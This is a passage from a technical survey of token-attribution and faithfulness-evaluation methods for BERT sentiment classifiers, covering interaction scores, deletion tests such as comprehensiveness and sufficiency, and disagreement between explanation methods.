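where s is the classifier's score. Jin and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 20, so each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier. They then score every phrase in the sentence's parse tree and colour the tree from single words up to the full sentence.

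In the toy function, plain occlusion gives "bad" a score of 3 in "not bad". Suppose the language model puts "not" before "bad" in one filling out of ten and uses neutral words in the rest. The differences are then 3 once and −3 nine times, so the averaged score for "bad" is −2.4. The phrase "not bad" still scores 2 when its surroundings are neutral. In the coloured tree, "bad" is negative and the phrase above it is positive, so a reader can see where the sentiment changes.

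The table gives results for BERT on SST-2. The word column is the correlation between a method's scores and the coefficients of a bag-of-words model, a linear classifier with one fixed weight per word. The phrase column is the correlation between the method's scores and people's sentiment ratings of SST phrases, which this BERT did not see in training.

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 |
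| Running BERT on the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GradSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampled contexts | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Contextual decomposition does much worse on BERT than on an LSTM, where its word correlation was 0.62, so success on LSTMs doesn't mean it will work well on BERT. Sampling contexts more than doubles its word correlation on BERT. SOC also beats plain occlusion by much less on the LSTM (0.72 against 0.65) than on BERT. On Yelp, a simpler method that averages over real training sentences instead of sampled ones slightly beat SOC for BERT (0.73 against 0.70), but it did poorly on SST phrases (0.47) because most long phrases never occur in the training data.

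Both tests measure agreement with expectations rather than faithfulness. A bag-of-words model gives "bad" the same negative weight in every sentence, so plain occlusion scores lower whenever it assigns "bad" a positive contribution in "not bad", even if BERT does use the word that way. SOC averages over contexts, as a bag-of-words coefficient in effect does, so this test favours it by design. Similarly, if BERT handles a phrase wrongly, a method that accurately shows the error disagrees with the human phrase ratings and scores lower.

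Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations of BERT's predictions by how much each would make them trust the model. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD and GradSHAP. This too could mean only that its colours match what people expect. Because SOC describes a phrase's average effect, a developer looking for errors could miss an unusual effect in one sentence.

### Sparse estimators for long reviews

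Older software for interaction indices computes a score for every pair or group up to a chosen size, which limits it to about 20 words. Newer methods assume that only a few groups matter and search for those. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the prediction negative. Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX reports an interaction between them.

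It works with Fourier coefficients, which rewrite the classifier's outputs on masked texts as one number for each group of words. For a text of n words, with f(S) for the output when only the words in S are visible, the coefficient of group T is

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the pair score of 6. Formulas can convert the coefficients into Shapley values and the usual interaction indices.

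SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into bundles and each set of runs gives only the sum of one bundle. If large coefficients are rare, most bundles contain no more than one. An error-correcting code, like those used in data transmission, then identifies which words that coefficient belongs to. For 100 words this takes about 20,000 runs, far fewer than an exhaustive search for groups of five would need. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if large coefficients are not rare.

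In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs roughly tenfold. They noticed that when a large group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. They therefore fit a set of decision trees, which learn such patterns well, to the classifier's outputs on masked texts and read the coefficients from the trees. For DistilBERT on IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

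Quality is measured here by the R² between the explanation's predictions and the classifier's real outputs on new masked copies, which is more informative than agreement with human ratings. As the number of runs grew, a linear fit with one number per word stopped improving on these reviews, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as expected if interactions matter to DistilBERT. But a typical copy hides about half of the review, so the R² mostly describes how DistilBERT treats fragments. The trees may also miss some negation. Each tree starts by splitting on a word that makes a difference on average, so a pair in which neither word does is hard to find. In the toy function, "bad" already has a coefficient of 0, although the coefficient of "not" is nonzero.

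ProxySHAP, from Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fits trees, then uses the same runs to estimate what the trees missed. It had lower error than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets, though many of these are tables of numbers and only some are text. The correction is most useful with fewer than 30 words. For groups of k words, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to

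$$\frac{n^{\,k-1}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

so going from pairs to triples in a 20-word sentence takes about 20 times as many runs for the same bound, and in a 200-word review about 200 times as many. Most SST-2 sentences are short enough for the correction and most IMDb reviews are not. For longer texts, Thies and colleagues recommend using the trees alone unless the number of runs is very large. Lower error also only means a better estimate of the chosen index. It cannot settle which index to choose.

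### Making the scores readable

Even with perfect estimates, there are too many scores to look at.

| Length | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more | Phrases in a two-way parse tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 | 19 |
| 200 words | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 199 |

Scoring every pair of words in a 20-word sentence is practical if the other words stay in place. It takes 211 runs: one on the full sentence, 20 with one word missing and 190 with two missing. SOC takes 1,560 runs to score the whole parse tree, including the single words. Averaging over all the other words takes much more computation. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough Shapley interaction index for all pairs of 500 inputs would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples, on a network far smaller than BERT.

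A grid of 190 coloured cells is still hard to read, so most researchers show only a selection. Dhamdhere and colleagues first pick the words with high single-word scores, then compute interactions only among those. This can miss negation. In the toy example, "bad" scores 0 under both Shapley values and integrated gradients, so the filter would discard it along with the interaction of 6. Ranking the pairs by their own scores avoids this problem and is feasible for a sentence.

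A short list of the strongest groups can be useful. Tsang and colleagues showed people two explanations of an LSTM's prediction for each of 40 sentences, one with a single group of words added. The majority preferred the explanation with the group for 65% of the sentences. This preference doesn't show that the groups are real, but the lists also exposed mistakes by the LSTM, which treated "too" with "bad", and "only" with "worse", as positive in almost every sentence where the interaction appeared. Someone reading separate scores for "too" and "bad" would probably have missed this. Longer lists are less helpful, and Kang and colleagues admit that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

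A parse tree for a 20-word sentence has only 19 phrases to colour and matches how people read, but it can show an interaction between two words only at the smallest phrase that contains both. In "I can't say, after a long flight, that it was great", that phrase is nearly the whole sentence, so its colour also reflects the other words. BERT often fails on sentences of this form, so developers most need to examine them. For these sentences, testing the suspected pair directly is simpler and takes four runs: the full sentence, the sentence without "can't", without "great", and without both.

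## Plausible and faithful heatmaps, and tests by deletion

Running the classifier on parts of a sentence can test a finished heatmap as well as a suspected pair of words. If the darkest words matter most to the classifier, deleting them should change the prediction more than deleting other words. People often compare heatmaps by whether the dark words look right, but that doesn't show whether those words matter most to the classifier.

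### Two separate properties

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should test separately whether an explanation is plausible (convincing to people) and whether it is faithful (accurate about the model's reasoning). A heatmap can have either property without the other.

Suppose a classifier associates the name "eastwood" with the positive label. A heatmap that colours only "eastwood" is faithful, and it is the one a developer most needs to see, but most people would take it for a mistake.

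In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested a system close to this case on film reviews. One network selects words from the review, and a second predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat the selected words as faithful by construction. When trained only on labels, the system classified reviews with an F1 score of 0.92, but its selected words matched the passages that people had marked with an F1 of only 0.32. Jacovi and Goldberg would want the claim of faithfulness tested even here, because the first network could determine the label itself and then select words that fit it.

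Their example of the opposite case is a program trained to imitate explanations that people wrote. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training connects its output to the model's reasoning. ExpNet, which learned its token scores from marked words, has the same weakness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also shouldn't depend on the correct label, because a faithful heatmap of a wrong prediction may well look wrong.

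They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies the model and someone will always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given classifier and kind of text. Even the best heatmap is only partly faithful for a phrase whose words interact, such as "not bad".

### What agreement with human markings measures

The film reviews in *ERASER* average 774 tokens, and people marked the passages that support each label. To score a heatmap against these passages, DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens by their heatmap scores and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked one. Individual annotators agreed well with the majority, with an average F1 of 0.80. But the original annotators didn't have to mark all the evidence, so a method could lose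 points for highlighting a word that supports the label but was left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people mark all the evidence in part of the dataset.

Even with complete markings, a heatmap scores lower if it accurately shows that the classifier uses words people would ignore. It can also score well without any connection to the classifier. Colouring every word that appears in a sentiment dictionary, without running BERT, would probably match the markings quite well.

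Agreement between a heatmap and human judgments is more informative once other evidence has shown that the heatmap is faithful, because it then measures whether the classifier relies on the same words as people do.

### Whether highlights help people notice errors

A heatmap could be worth showing to people if it helped them spot wrong predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), using RoBERTa classifiers for beer and book reviews. They chose 50 reviews of each kind so that RoBERTa was right on 84%, about as often as people. Participants labelled the reviews, with a bonus for accuracy, and saw the right answer after each one. Some worked alone, some saw RoBERTa's label and confidence, and others also saw LIME highlights. Each group had around 100 people.

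On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. Showing them RoBERTa's label and confidence raised this to 89%, which was also higher than RoBERTa's own accuracy. Adding highlights for the predicted label brought no further improvement (88%), and the difference was not significant on book reviews either.

The averages hide two effects. On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when RoBERTa was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its label more often either way. On book reviews, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when RoBERTa was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its errors there were on easy reviews, so people learned to distrust it. But RoBERTa made only eight errors in each set, so a few unusual reviews could account for either result.

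They also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when RoBERTa's confidence was low. People then followed its uncertain predictions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In the most telling comparison, one of the researchers picked the highlights by hand, choosing a short, convincing phrase for each label. These highlights contained no information about how RoBERTa had reached its label. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its label and confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Accuracy did not rise significantly in either case.

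A better result would not have established faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust predictions with coloured punctuation, and their accuracy would improve, but the colours would still not show which words the classifier used.

### Faithfulness judged by eye

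Some recent comparisons still judge faithfulness by how a heatmap looks. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients, attention rollout and KernelSHAP on DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, and rates integrated gradients as highly faithful. It defines faithfulness as how far the highlighted tokens match "features that plausibly influence the model's prediction". Integrated gradients did well because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often highlighted [CLS] and punctuation.

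Integrated gradients may be the most faithful of the three, but Kancharla did not test this by deleting words. A dark [CLS] isn't clearly an error, because the classifier predicts the label from that position. Kancharla also praises integrated gradients for its stability, but a method without random sampling gives the same scores every time, whether or not they are right.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied integrated gradients to a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts with 83% accuracy. In a deletion test, masking the tokens with the highest scores had weak or even negative effects on the prediction. The task is not sentiment and the test set has only 48 transcripts, but the result suggests that an accurate classifier and a respected method don't guarantee a faithful heatmap.

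### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common deletion scores come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let p be the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without }r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r\text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words, and *low* sufficiency is good because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

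The toy classifier gives "not bad" a 0.88 probability of being positive. If a heatmap highlights only "not", deleting that word leaves "bad", with a probability of 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.83. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.27, so sufficiency is 0.61. Both numbers are high, which is typical of a negator, because the positive prediction depends on "not" but also requires a word for it to negate.

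Other kinds of words have different pairs of scores. In the table, "dreadful" lowers the margin by 3, "film" leaves it unchanged, and one "awful" is enough to bring the margin to −3.

| Text | Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | not | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| not bad | bad | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| not bad | both words | 0.38 | 0 |
| dreadful film | dreadful | 0.45 | 0 |
| awful, awful | one "awful" | 0 | 0 |

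The third row shows a weakness of comprehensiveness. Highlighting both words of "not bad" is the better explanation, yet its comprehensiveness is less than half that of highlighting "not" alone. Deleting both words leaves an empty text, which the classifier scores as neutral, while deleting only "not" leaves the negative word "bad". The better explanation does score better on sufficiency. The last row shows the opposite of the negation case, since one "awful" is enough for the prediction but that particular copy isn't necessary.

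A heatmap ranks words rather than selecting a fixed set, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, or keep only those, and average the results. The next table shows their results for film reviews. The classifier passes BERT's output through an LSTM and a single attention layer, so "attention" here means that layer's weights, not those of BERT's own heads.

| Scores | Match with marked passages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
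|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention best matches the passages that people marked, while LIME barely beats random scores on this measure. LIME has the best results on both deletion tests, so a developer's choice of method would depend on whether they judged it by agreement with people or by deletion. The deletion tests do suit LIME, because its scores also come from removing words.

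### Texts unlike the training data

Like removal scores, deletion tests depend on how the classifier handles texts unlike its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing any word with [MASK] leaves only [MASK], an input that never occurs in the training data. The model's output for this input, and therefore every deletion score, depends largely on factors such as random initialization.

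One reply is that the scores are still correct, because removing the word did change the classifier's output. Hase and colleagues accept this for any single trained classifier. They object that people expect a heatmap, or a test of one, to reflect what the classifier learned from data, and the classifier's behaviour on strange fragments may reflect something else.

The method of removing words has a large effect on accuracy. When Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens at random from SST-2 sentences, replacing them with zero vectors left BERT's accuracy as much as 10.5 points lower than replacing them with [MASK]. Masking and a similar method, which stops the other tokens from attending to the removed ones, worked best. Sampling replacement words from a language model, which is meant to keep the text natural, often did more than ten points worse than the best option across their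 experiments. A sampled word can add its own sentiment, so the lower accuracy may reflect a change in the sentence's meaning rather than input unlike the text BERT was trained on.

To remedy this, Hase and colleagues include such fragments in fine-tuning. They add a second copy of each training text that keeps the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell only slightly, from 92.9% to 92.4%. The table shows deletion scores in percentage points for the 500 shortest test sentences, averaged over ten training runs. Anchors looks for a few words that preserve the prediction when other words change. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

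| Method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary BERT | With fragments in training | Sufficiency, ordinary BERT | With fragments in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 30.0 | 24.2 | 3.4 | 17.7 |
| LIME | 52.4 | 45.8 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Random search | 56.1 | 49.0 | −0.9 | 2.7 |

All the scores got worse, because ordinary BERT more readily assigns extreme probabilities to sentence fragments. Part of a high score on an ordinary classifier therefore comes from its odd behaviour on broken sentences. But the three methods stayed in the same order, so on SST-2 the objection seems to affect the size of the scores more than the choice of method.

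### Retraining and fine-tuning with masks

An older remedy is to retrain the classifier. The researcher masks the highest-scoring words throughout the dataset, trains a new classifier on the masked texts, and measures how much accuracy drops. Masked test inputs then resemble the data the classifier was trained on.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* lists several problems with this test. Training a new model for every method and every share of masked words takes a lot of computation. The pattern of masks can also reveal the correct label. Most seriously, the test measures the new classifier rather than the one that produced the heatmap. If one copy of "awful" is masked in a text such as "awful, awful", the new classifier can learn from the other, so a word that the heatmap correctly marked as important can seem unimportant. A later version of the test reduces this last problem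 by recalculating the scores after each round of masking.

The alternative it proposes requires only one fine-tuning run. The program leaves half of each training batch intact and masks a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all of it. The resulting RoBERTa classifiers were about as accurate on unmasked text as ordinarily fine-tuned ones, although training took roughly twice as many passes over the data. When every token was masked, only the ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label. In a statistical test of the models' internal vectors, masked texts consistently resembled training data only after fine-tuning with masking.

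The faithfulness test masks the top-scoring tokens in steps, for example 10% at a time, and recalculates the token scores after each step. The next table shows how many percentage points performance on SST-2 fell below its level with random masking, averaged over all shares of masked tokens.

| Method | Signed scores | Unsigned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | not applicable | 12.2 |
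| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | not applicable |

Signed gradient times input did worse than random masking, probably because of the sign, since the unsigned version did better than random. This fits what Ali and colleagues found about LayerNorm, which makes the sign of these scores hard to interpret in BERT-style models. Keeping the sign greatly improved integrated gradients and occlusion, and probably did the same for DecompX in its masking test.

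Retraining and mask fine-tuning put the three unsigned methods tested both ways in the same order. With retraining, integrated gradients scored 33% of the best possible result for an unsigned method, the gradient norm 26%, and gradient times input 19%. With mask fine-tuning, they scored 45%, 40%, and 24%, respectively. The matching order is reassuring because the two tests have different weaknesses.

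Both still leave a gap between the test and what a reader sees, because the scores change after every masking step but a reader sees only the first heatmap. Mask fine-tuning also can't check a classifier already in service without replacing it. The results can't show that mask fine-tuning makes heatmaps more faithful, because the same test would be invalid on a classifier trained without it.

### Raising the scores without a better explanation

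Beam search has the best result in the last table because it optimises the test, searching for the masking order that damages the prediction most. Random search also optimises the test in Hase and colleagues' experiment, where it beat LIME on SST-2 with the same limit of 1,000 runs per explanation.

This is fair if importance simply means the effect of removing words, because a search then finds the most important words. Hase and colleagues take this view and recommend using search to explain predictions. But if deletion scores are only an indirect sign of faithfulness, a search will also exploit their flaws. In the toy example, a search for the highest comprehensiveness would highlight "not" and leave out "bad", because the complete explanation scores lower.

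In 2023, Hsia and colleagues raised the more damaging objection that someone can improve the scores without improving the explanations. Suppose a developer changes only the toy classifier's outputs on single words, so that the probability of "positive" is 0.99 for "not" and 0.01 for "bad". The full phrase "not bad" still gets 0.88, and a gradient heatmap need not change, because it depends on the classifier's behaviour close to the full text. Yet the comprehensiveness of "not" rises from 0.83 to 0.87 and its sufficiency improves from 0.61 to −0.11, so "not" now scores as a nearly perfect explanation of the prediction.

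A developer testing an ordinary classifier has little reason to worry about deliberate tampering, but changes to training made for legitimate reasons can affect deletion scores in similar ways. For example, including fragments in the training data lowered BERT's comprehensiveness by six or seven points. Deletion scores are therefore much safer for comparing heatmaps of one classifier than for comparing classifiers.

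### Comparing different models

Firmawan and Darnoto make both kinds of comparison in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in 200 IMDb reviews and recorded the average change in the classifier's confidence. For BERT, masking the top five tokens changed confidence by 42.7 points when the tokens were ranked by SHAP and 28.4 points when they were ranked by last-layer attention. This is fair evidence that SHAP is better than attention on this classifier, but without a random baseline, it's unclear how good either result is. They also ignore the sign of the change, so a rise in confidence counts as a success.

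They then compare models and conclude that explanations are more faithful for DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, than for DistilBERT (49.3 points versus 38.5 with SHAP). The scores don't justify that conclusion, because they also depend on what each model predicts for an empty text. Suppose two classifiers both give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, but on an empty text one gives 0.5 and the other 0.8. Deleting the whole review lowers the probability by 0.45 for the first classifier and by only 0.15 for the second. The first will tend to have higher scores even if both heatmaps are equally good.

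Normalisation divides by this difference. With p(0) for the output on an input of zeros, the formulas in Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, amount to

$$\mathrm{NC}=\frac{\max(0,\;p(x)-p(x\text{ without }r))}{p(x)-p(0)},\qquad \mathrm{NS}=1-\frac{\max(0,\;p(x)-p(r\text{ alone}))}{p(x)-p(0)}$$

when the full text has the higher probability. NC is normalised comprehensiveness and NS is normalised sufficiency, and high values are good for both. Highlighting all of "not bad" now gives 1 on both scales. But highlighting only "not" gives an NC of 2.19, more than twice the score of the complete explanation, and an NS of −0.61. Normalisation assumes that an empty text is as far as the classifier can move from its prediction. With negation, a fragment can move it much further.

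The same thing happens on real sentences. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, signed occlusion scored 171% of the supposed maximum on SST-2, because masking the supporting words made RoBERTa predict the opposite label instead of just becoming uncertain. An input of zeros is also unlike anything in BERT's training data, so the correction depends on one more unreliable output.

### Soft deletion

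Ordinary deletion treats all the highlighted words alike. Two heatmaps with the same top two words get the same result when those words are deleted, even if one scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.6 and 0.5. Zhao and Aletras's soft deletion takes the scores into account. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the rest to zero, so a word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers. To measure comprehensiveness, it uses the score as the probability of setting each number to zero, so the same word loses about 90% of them. Soft deletion also avoids removing whole words, although BERT was not trained on partly erased words any more than on missing ones.

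To check the scores, Zhao and Aletras paired each real heatmap with a random one for the same text and counted how often the real one scored higher. On average across four tasks, one of which was BERT on SST, soft deletion raised this rate from 0.39 to 0.53 for normalised comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for normalised sufficiency.

Soft deletion is clearly better by this measure, but random guessing would reach 0.5. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low values, but even the best test, at 0.53, often failed to score a real heatmap above a random one. The check also assumes that attribution methods beat random scores, which may not be true of some of the real heatmaps.

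Soft deletion is also flawed because a heatmap with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which by itself tends to preserve the prediction. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this with Llama on IMDb, using a version of soft deletion that keeps or removes whole tokens. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Higher is better in the last column.

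| Scores | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat integrated gradients easily, almost certainly because they kept more than four times as many words.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise all m scores in a text to a power α, chosen so that every heatmap keeps the same expected share π of the words:

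$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one heatmap gives "not" and "bad" scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64 and 0.36. Without the correction, the toy classifier's average probability of "positive" is 0.55 with the first heatmap and 0.43 with the second. With the correction and a π of 0.5, α is 2 for the first heatmap and 1 for the second, so both have scores of 0.64 and 0.36 and get the same result.

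Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under the resulting curve. This correction removed the absurd result in the table. On IMDb, integrated gradients now beat random scores for sufficiency on both models they tested, Llama and Mistral, with 0.585 against 0.551 on one and 0.463 against 0.401 on the other.

The comprehensiveness results on SST-2 are much less encouraging. Random scores beat seven of the eight attribution methods on one model and all eight on the other. Neither model is a BERT classifier, and the methods may do better on BERT. But if random scores win, either the heatmaps are poor or the test doesn't rank good heatmaps above random scores, and more deletion tests can't show which. To find out, researchers need texts in which they already know what the classifier relies on, such as texts with planted words.

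## Disagreement between methods and tests with planted words

For one BERT classifier and one SST-2 sentence, Bastings and colleagues found that the name "eastwood" ranked highest by gradient norm, lowest by LIME and in the middle by integrated gradients. The highest and lowest ranks could both be right, because a gradient norm can't be negative, while the lowest score in a LIME heatmap often is. If "eastwood" pushed the classifier strongly away from its predicted label, the output would be very sensitive to the name, and the name would also have the most negative contribution. The middle rank under integrated gradients fits this explanation less well, and one sentence isn't enough to test the explanation when nobody knows how much the classifier uses the name.

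### How often methods agree

Neely, Schouten and colleagues measured agreement on a larger scale in *Order in the Court* (2021). They trained DistilBERT and an LSTM on five datasets, scored the tokens of 500 test texts from each dataset, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so unrelated rankings get about 0. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens. Two others, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are fast approximations of Shapley values based on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

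| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDb | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.286 | 0.105 | 0.497 | 0.654 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.473 | 0.585 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.868 | 0.733 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.806 | 0.702 |

LIME and integrated gradients have a tau of 0.286, which means they put 64% of token pairs in the same order. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have a tau of 0.050, which means they agree on 52.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Over all five datasets, the methods had an average tau of 0.109 on DistilBERT and 0.428 on the LSTM. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they had met conflicting explanations in their daily work.

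Tau can exaggerate disagreement because it gives the order of two negligible words as much weight as the order of two important ones. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) shows this with two invented heatmaps of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". In both, "great" has by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80). The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. A reader would hardly see a difference, but tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

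On real DistilBERT classifiers, switching to Pearson's correlation raised the agreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT from 0.10 to 0.20 on SST-2 and from 0.13 to 0.27 on IMDb. So the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement, but most of it remains. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of their study, reports that Pearson's correlation gave results similar to tau.

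Methods may agree more on the top word than on the words ranked below it. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* lists the top three tokens by SHAP and by two methods that combine attention with gradients. For "complete lack of originality, cleverness or even visible effort", all three methods rank "lack" first. The next two tokens are "complete" and "of" in one list, "clever" and "or" in another, and "or" and "even" in the third. If this example is typical, readers can put some trust in the darkest word in a short sentence's heatmap, but very little in the second and third darkest.

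### Errors or different questions

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of its inputs, so when two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues argue instead that a ranking may capture only a small part of what a model does, so many different rankings could be equally faithful.

The toy classifier for "not bad" supports the second view. Removing "not" changes the margin by 5, and removing "bad" changes it by 3, so "not" matters more by this measure. But when each word is scored alone, "bad" matters more, with a margin of −3 compared with −1 for "not". Both calculations are exact, and nothing else about the classifier makes one ranking the true one.

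This defence doesn't cover every disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate Shapley values, yet their tau on SST-2 is 0.042. Unless most of the scores are nearly tied, at least one must be a poor approximation. Neely and colleagues conclude only that we shouldn't assume the two are interchangeable, which seems too lenient.

Sarpong and Commey propose a way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as tokens or whole words, then compares their baselines and how they treat missing words. Finally, the researcher estimates each method's numerical error by rerunning it with more computation. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all these checks. On "eastwood", the gradient norm and LIME fail the first comparisons because they compute different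 quantities, so they should not be expected to always agree.

Training can also change how much methods agree. Jukić and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with an added penalty that keeps each token's final vector close to its input embedding. On SST-2, the average tau between methods rose from 0.15 to 0.33, and the penalty generally reduced accuracy only slightly. They suspect that methods disagree because the model mixes the tokens' vectors so thoroughly. That's plausible, and it fits both views, because a model with less mixing may be easier to explain and may also have fewer interactions for the methods to divide differently. But this approach doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because the heatmaps describe the newly trained one.

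Some disagreement may come from biases in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels. No token or position could help predict the label, and the models did no better than chance. The highest-scoring tokens still followed a pattern. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. On BERT, the position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the input.

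Kamp and colleagues reason that if these preferences came only from the model, all six methods they tested would share them. Their argument assumes that the methods measure the same thing. A model trained on random labels could have its steepest gradients at the first position, and a gradient heatmap would accurately reflect them. The experiment still shows that a heatmap can have a consistent pattern even when the classifier has learned nothing useful.

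The low agreement rates therefore can't show which methods are faulty, and even high agreement wouldn't show that the methods are right, because two methods can share an error. Neely and colleagues recommend diagnostic tests instead in their 2021 paper. In the 2022 version, they recommend that people check whether explanations match their intuition. That is worse advice for anyone who wants faithful heatmaps, because it tests only whether the heatmaps are plausible.

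### Four methods on four sentiment datasets

Wu and Ong ran one such diagnostic test on BERT classifiers for SST-5, IMDb, Yelp Full and the SemEval tweet dataset. They compared the gradient norm, gradient times input, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and attention tracing. Attention tracing uses only the attention weights to pass relevance back through the layers. Unlike attention rollout, it ignores the residual connections. All four scores were unsigned in this study.

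Wu and Ong took test texts that BERT had classified correctly and deleted words in order of their scores, highest first. Accuracy fell along similar curves for the first three methods, while the curve for attention tracing stayed close to the one for random deletion. BERT's odd behaviour on broken sentences affects all the curves, including the random one, so it can't easily explain why attention tracing did so much worse than the other methods.

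They also correlated the scores from two separately fine-tuned copies of each classifier:

| Method | SST-5 | SemEval | IMDb | Yelp Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Attention tracing | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

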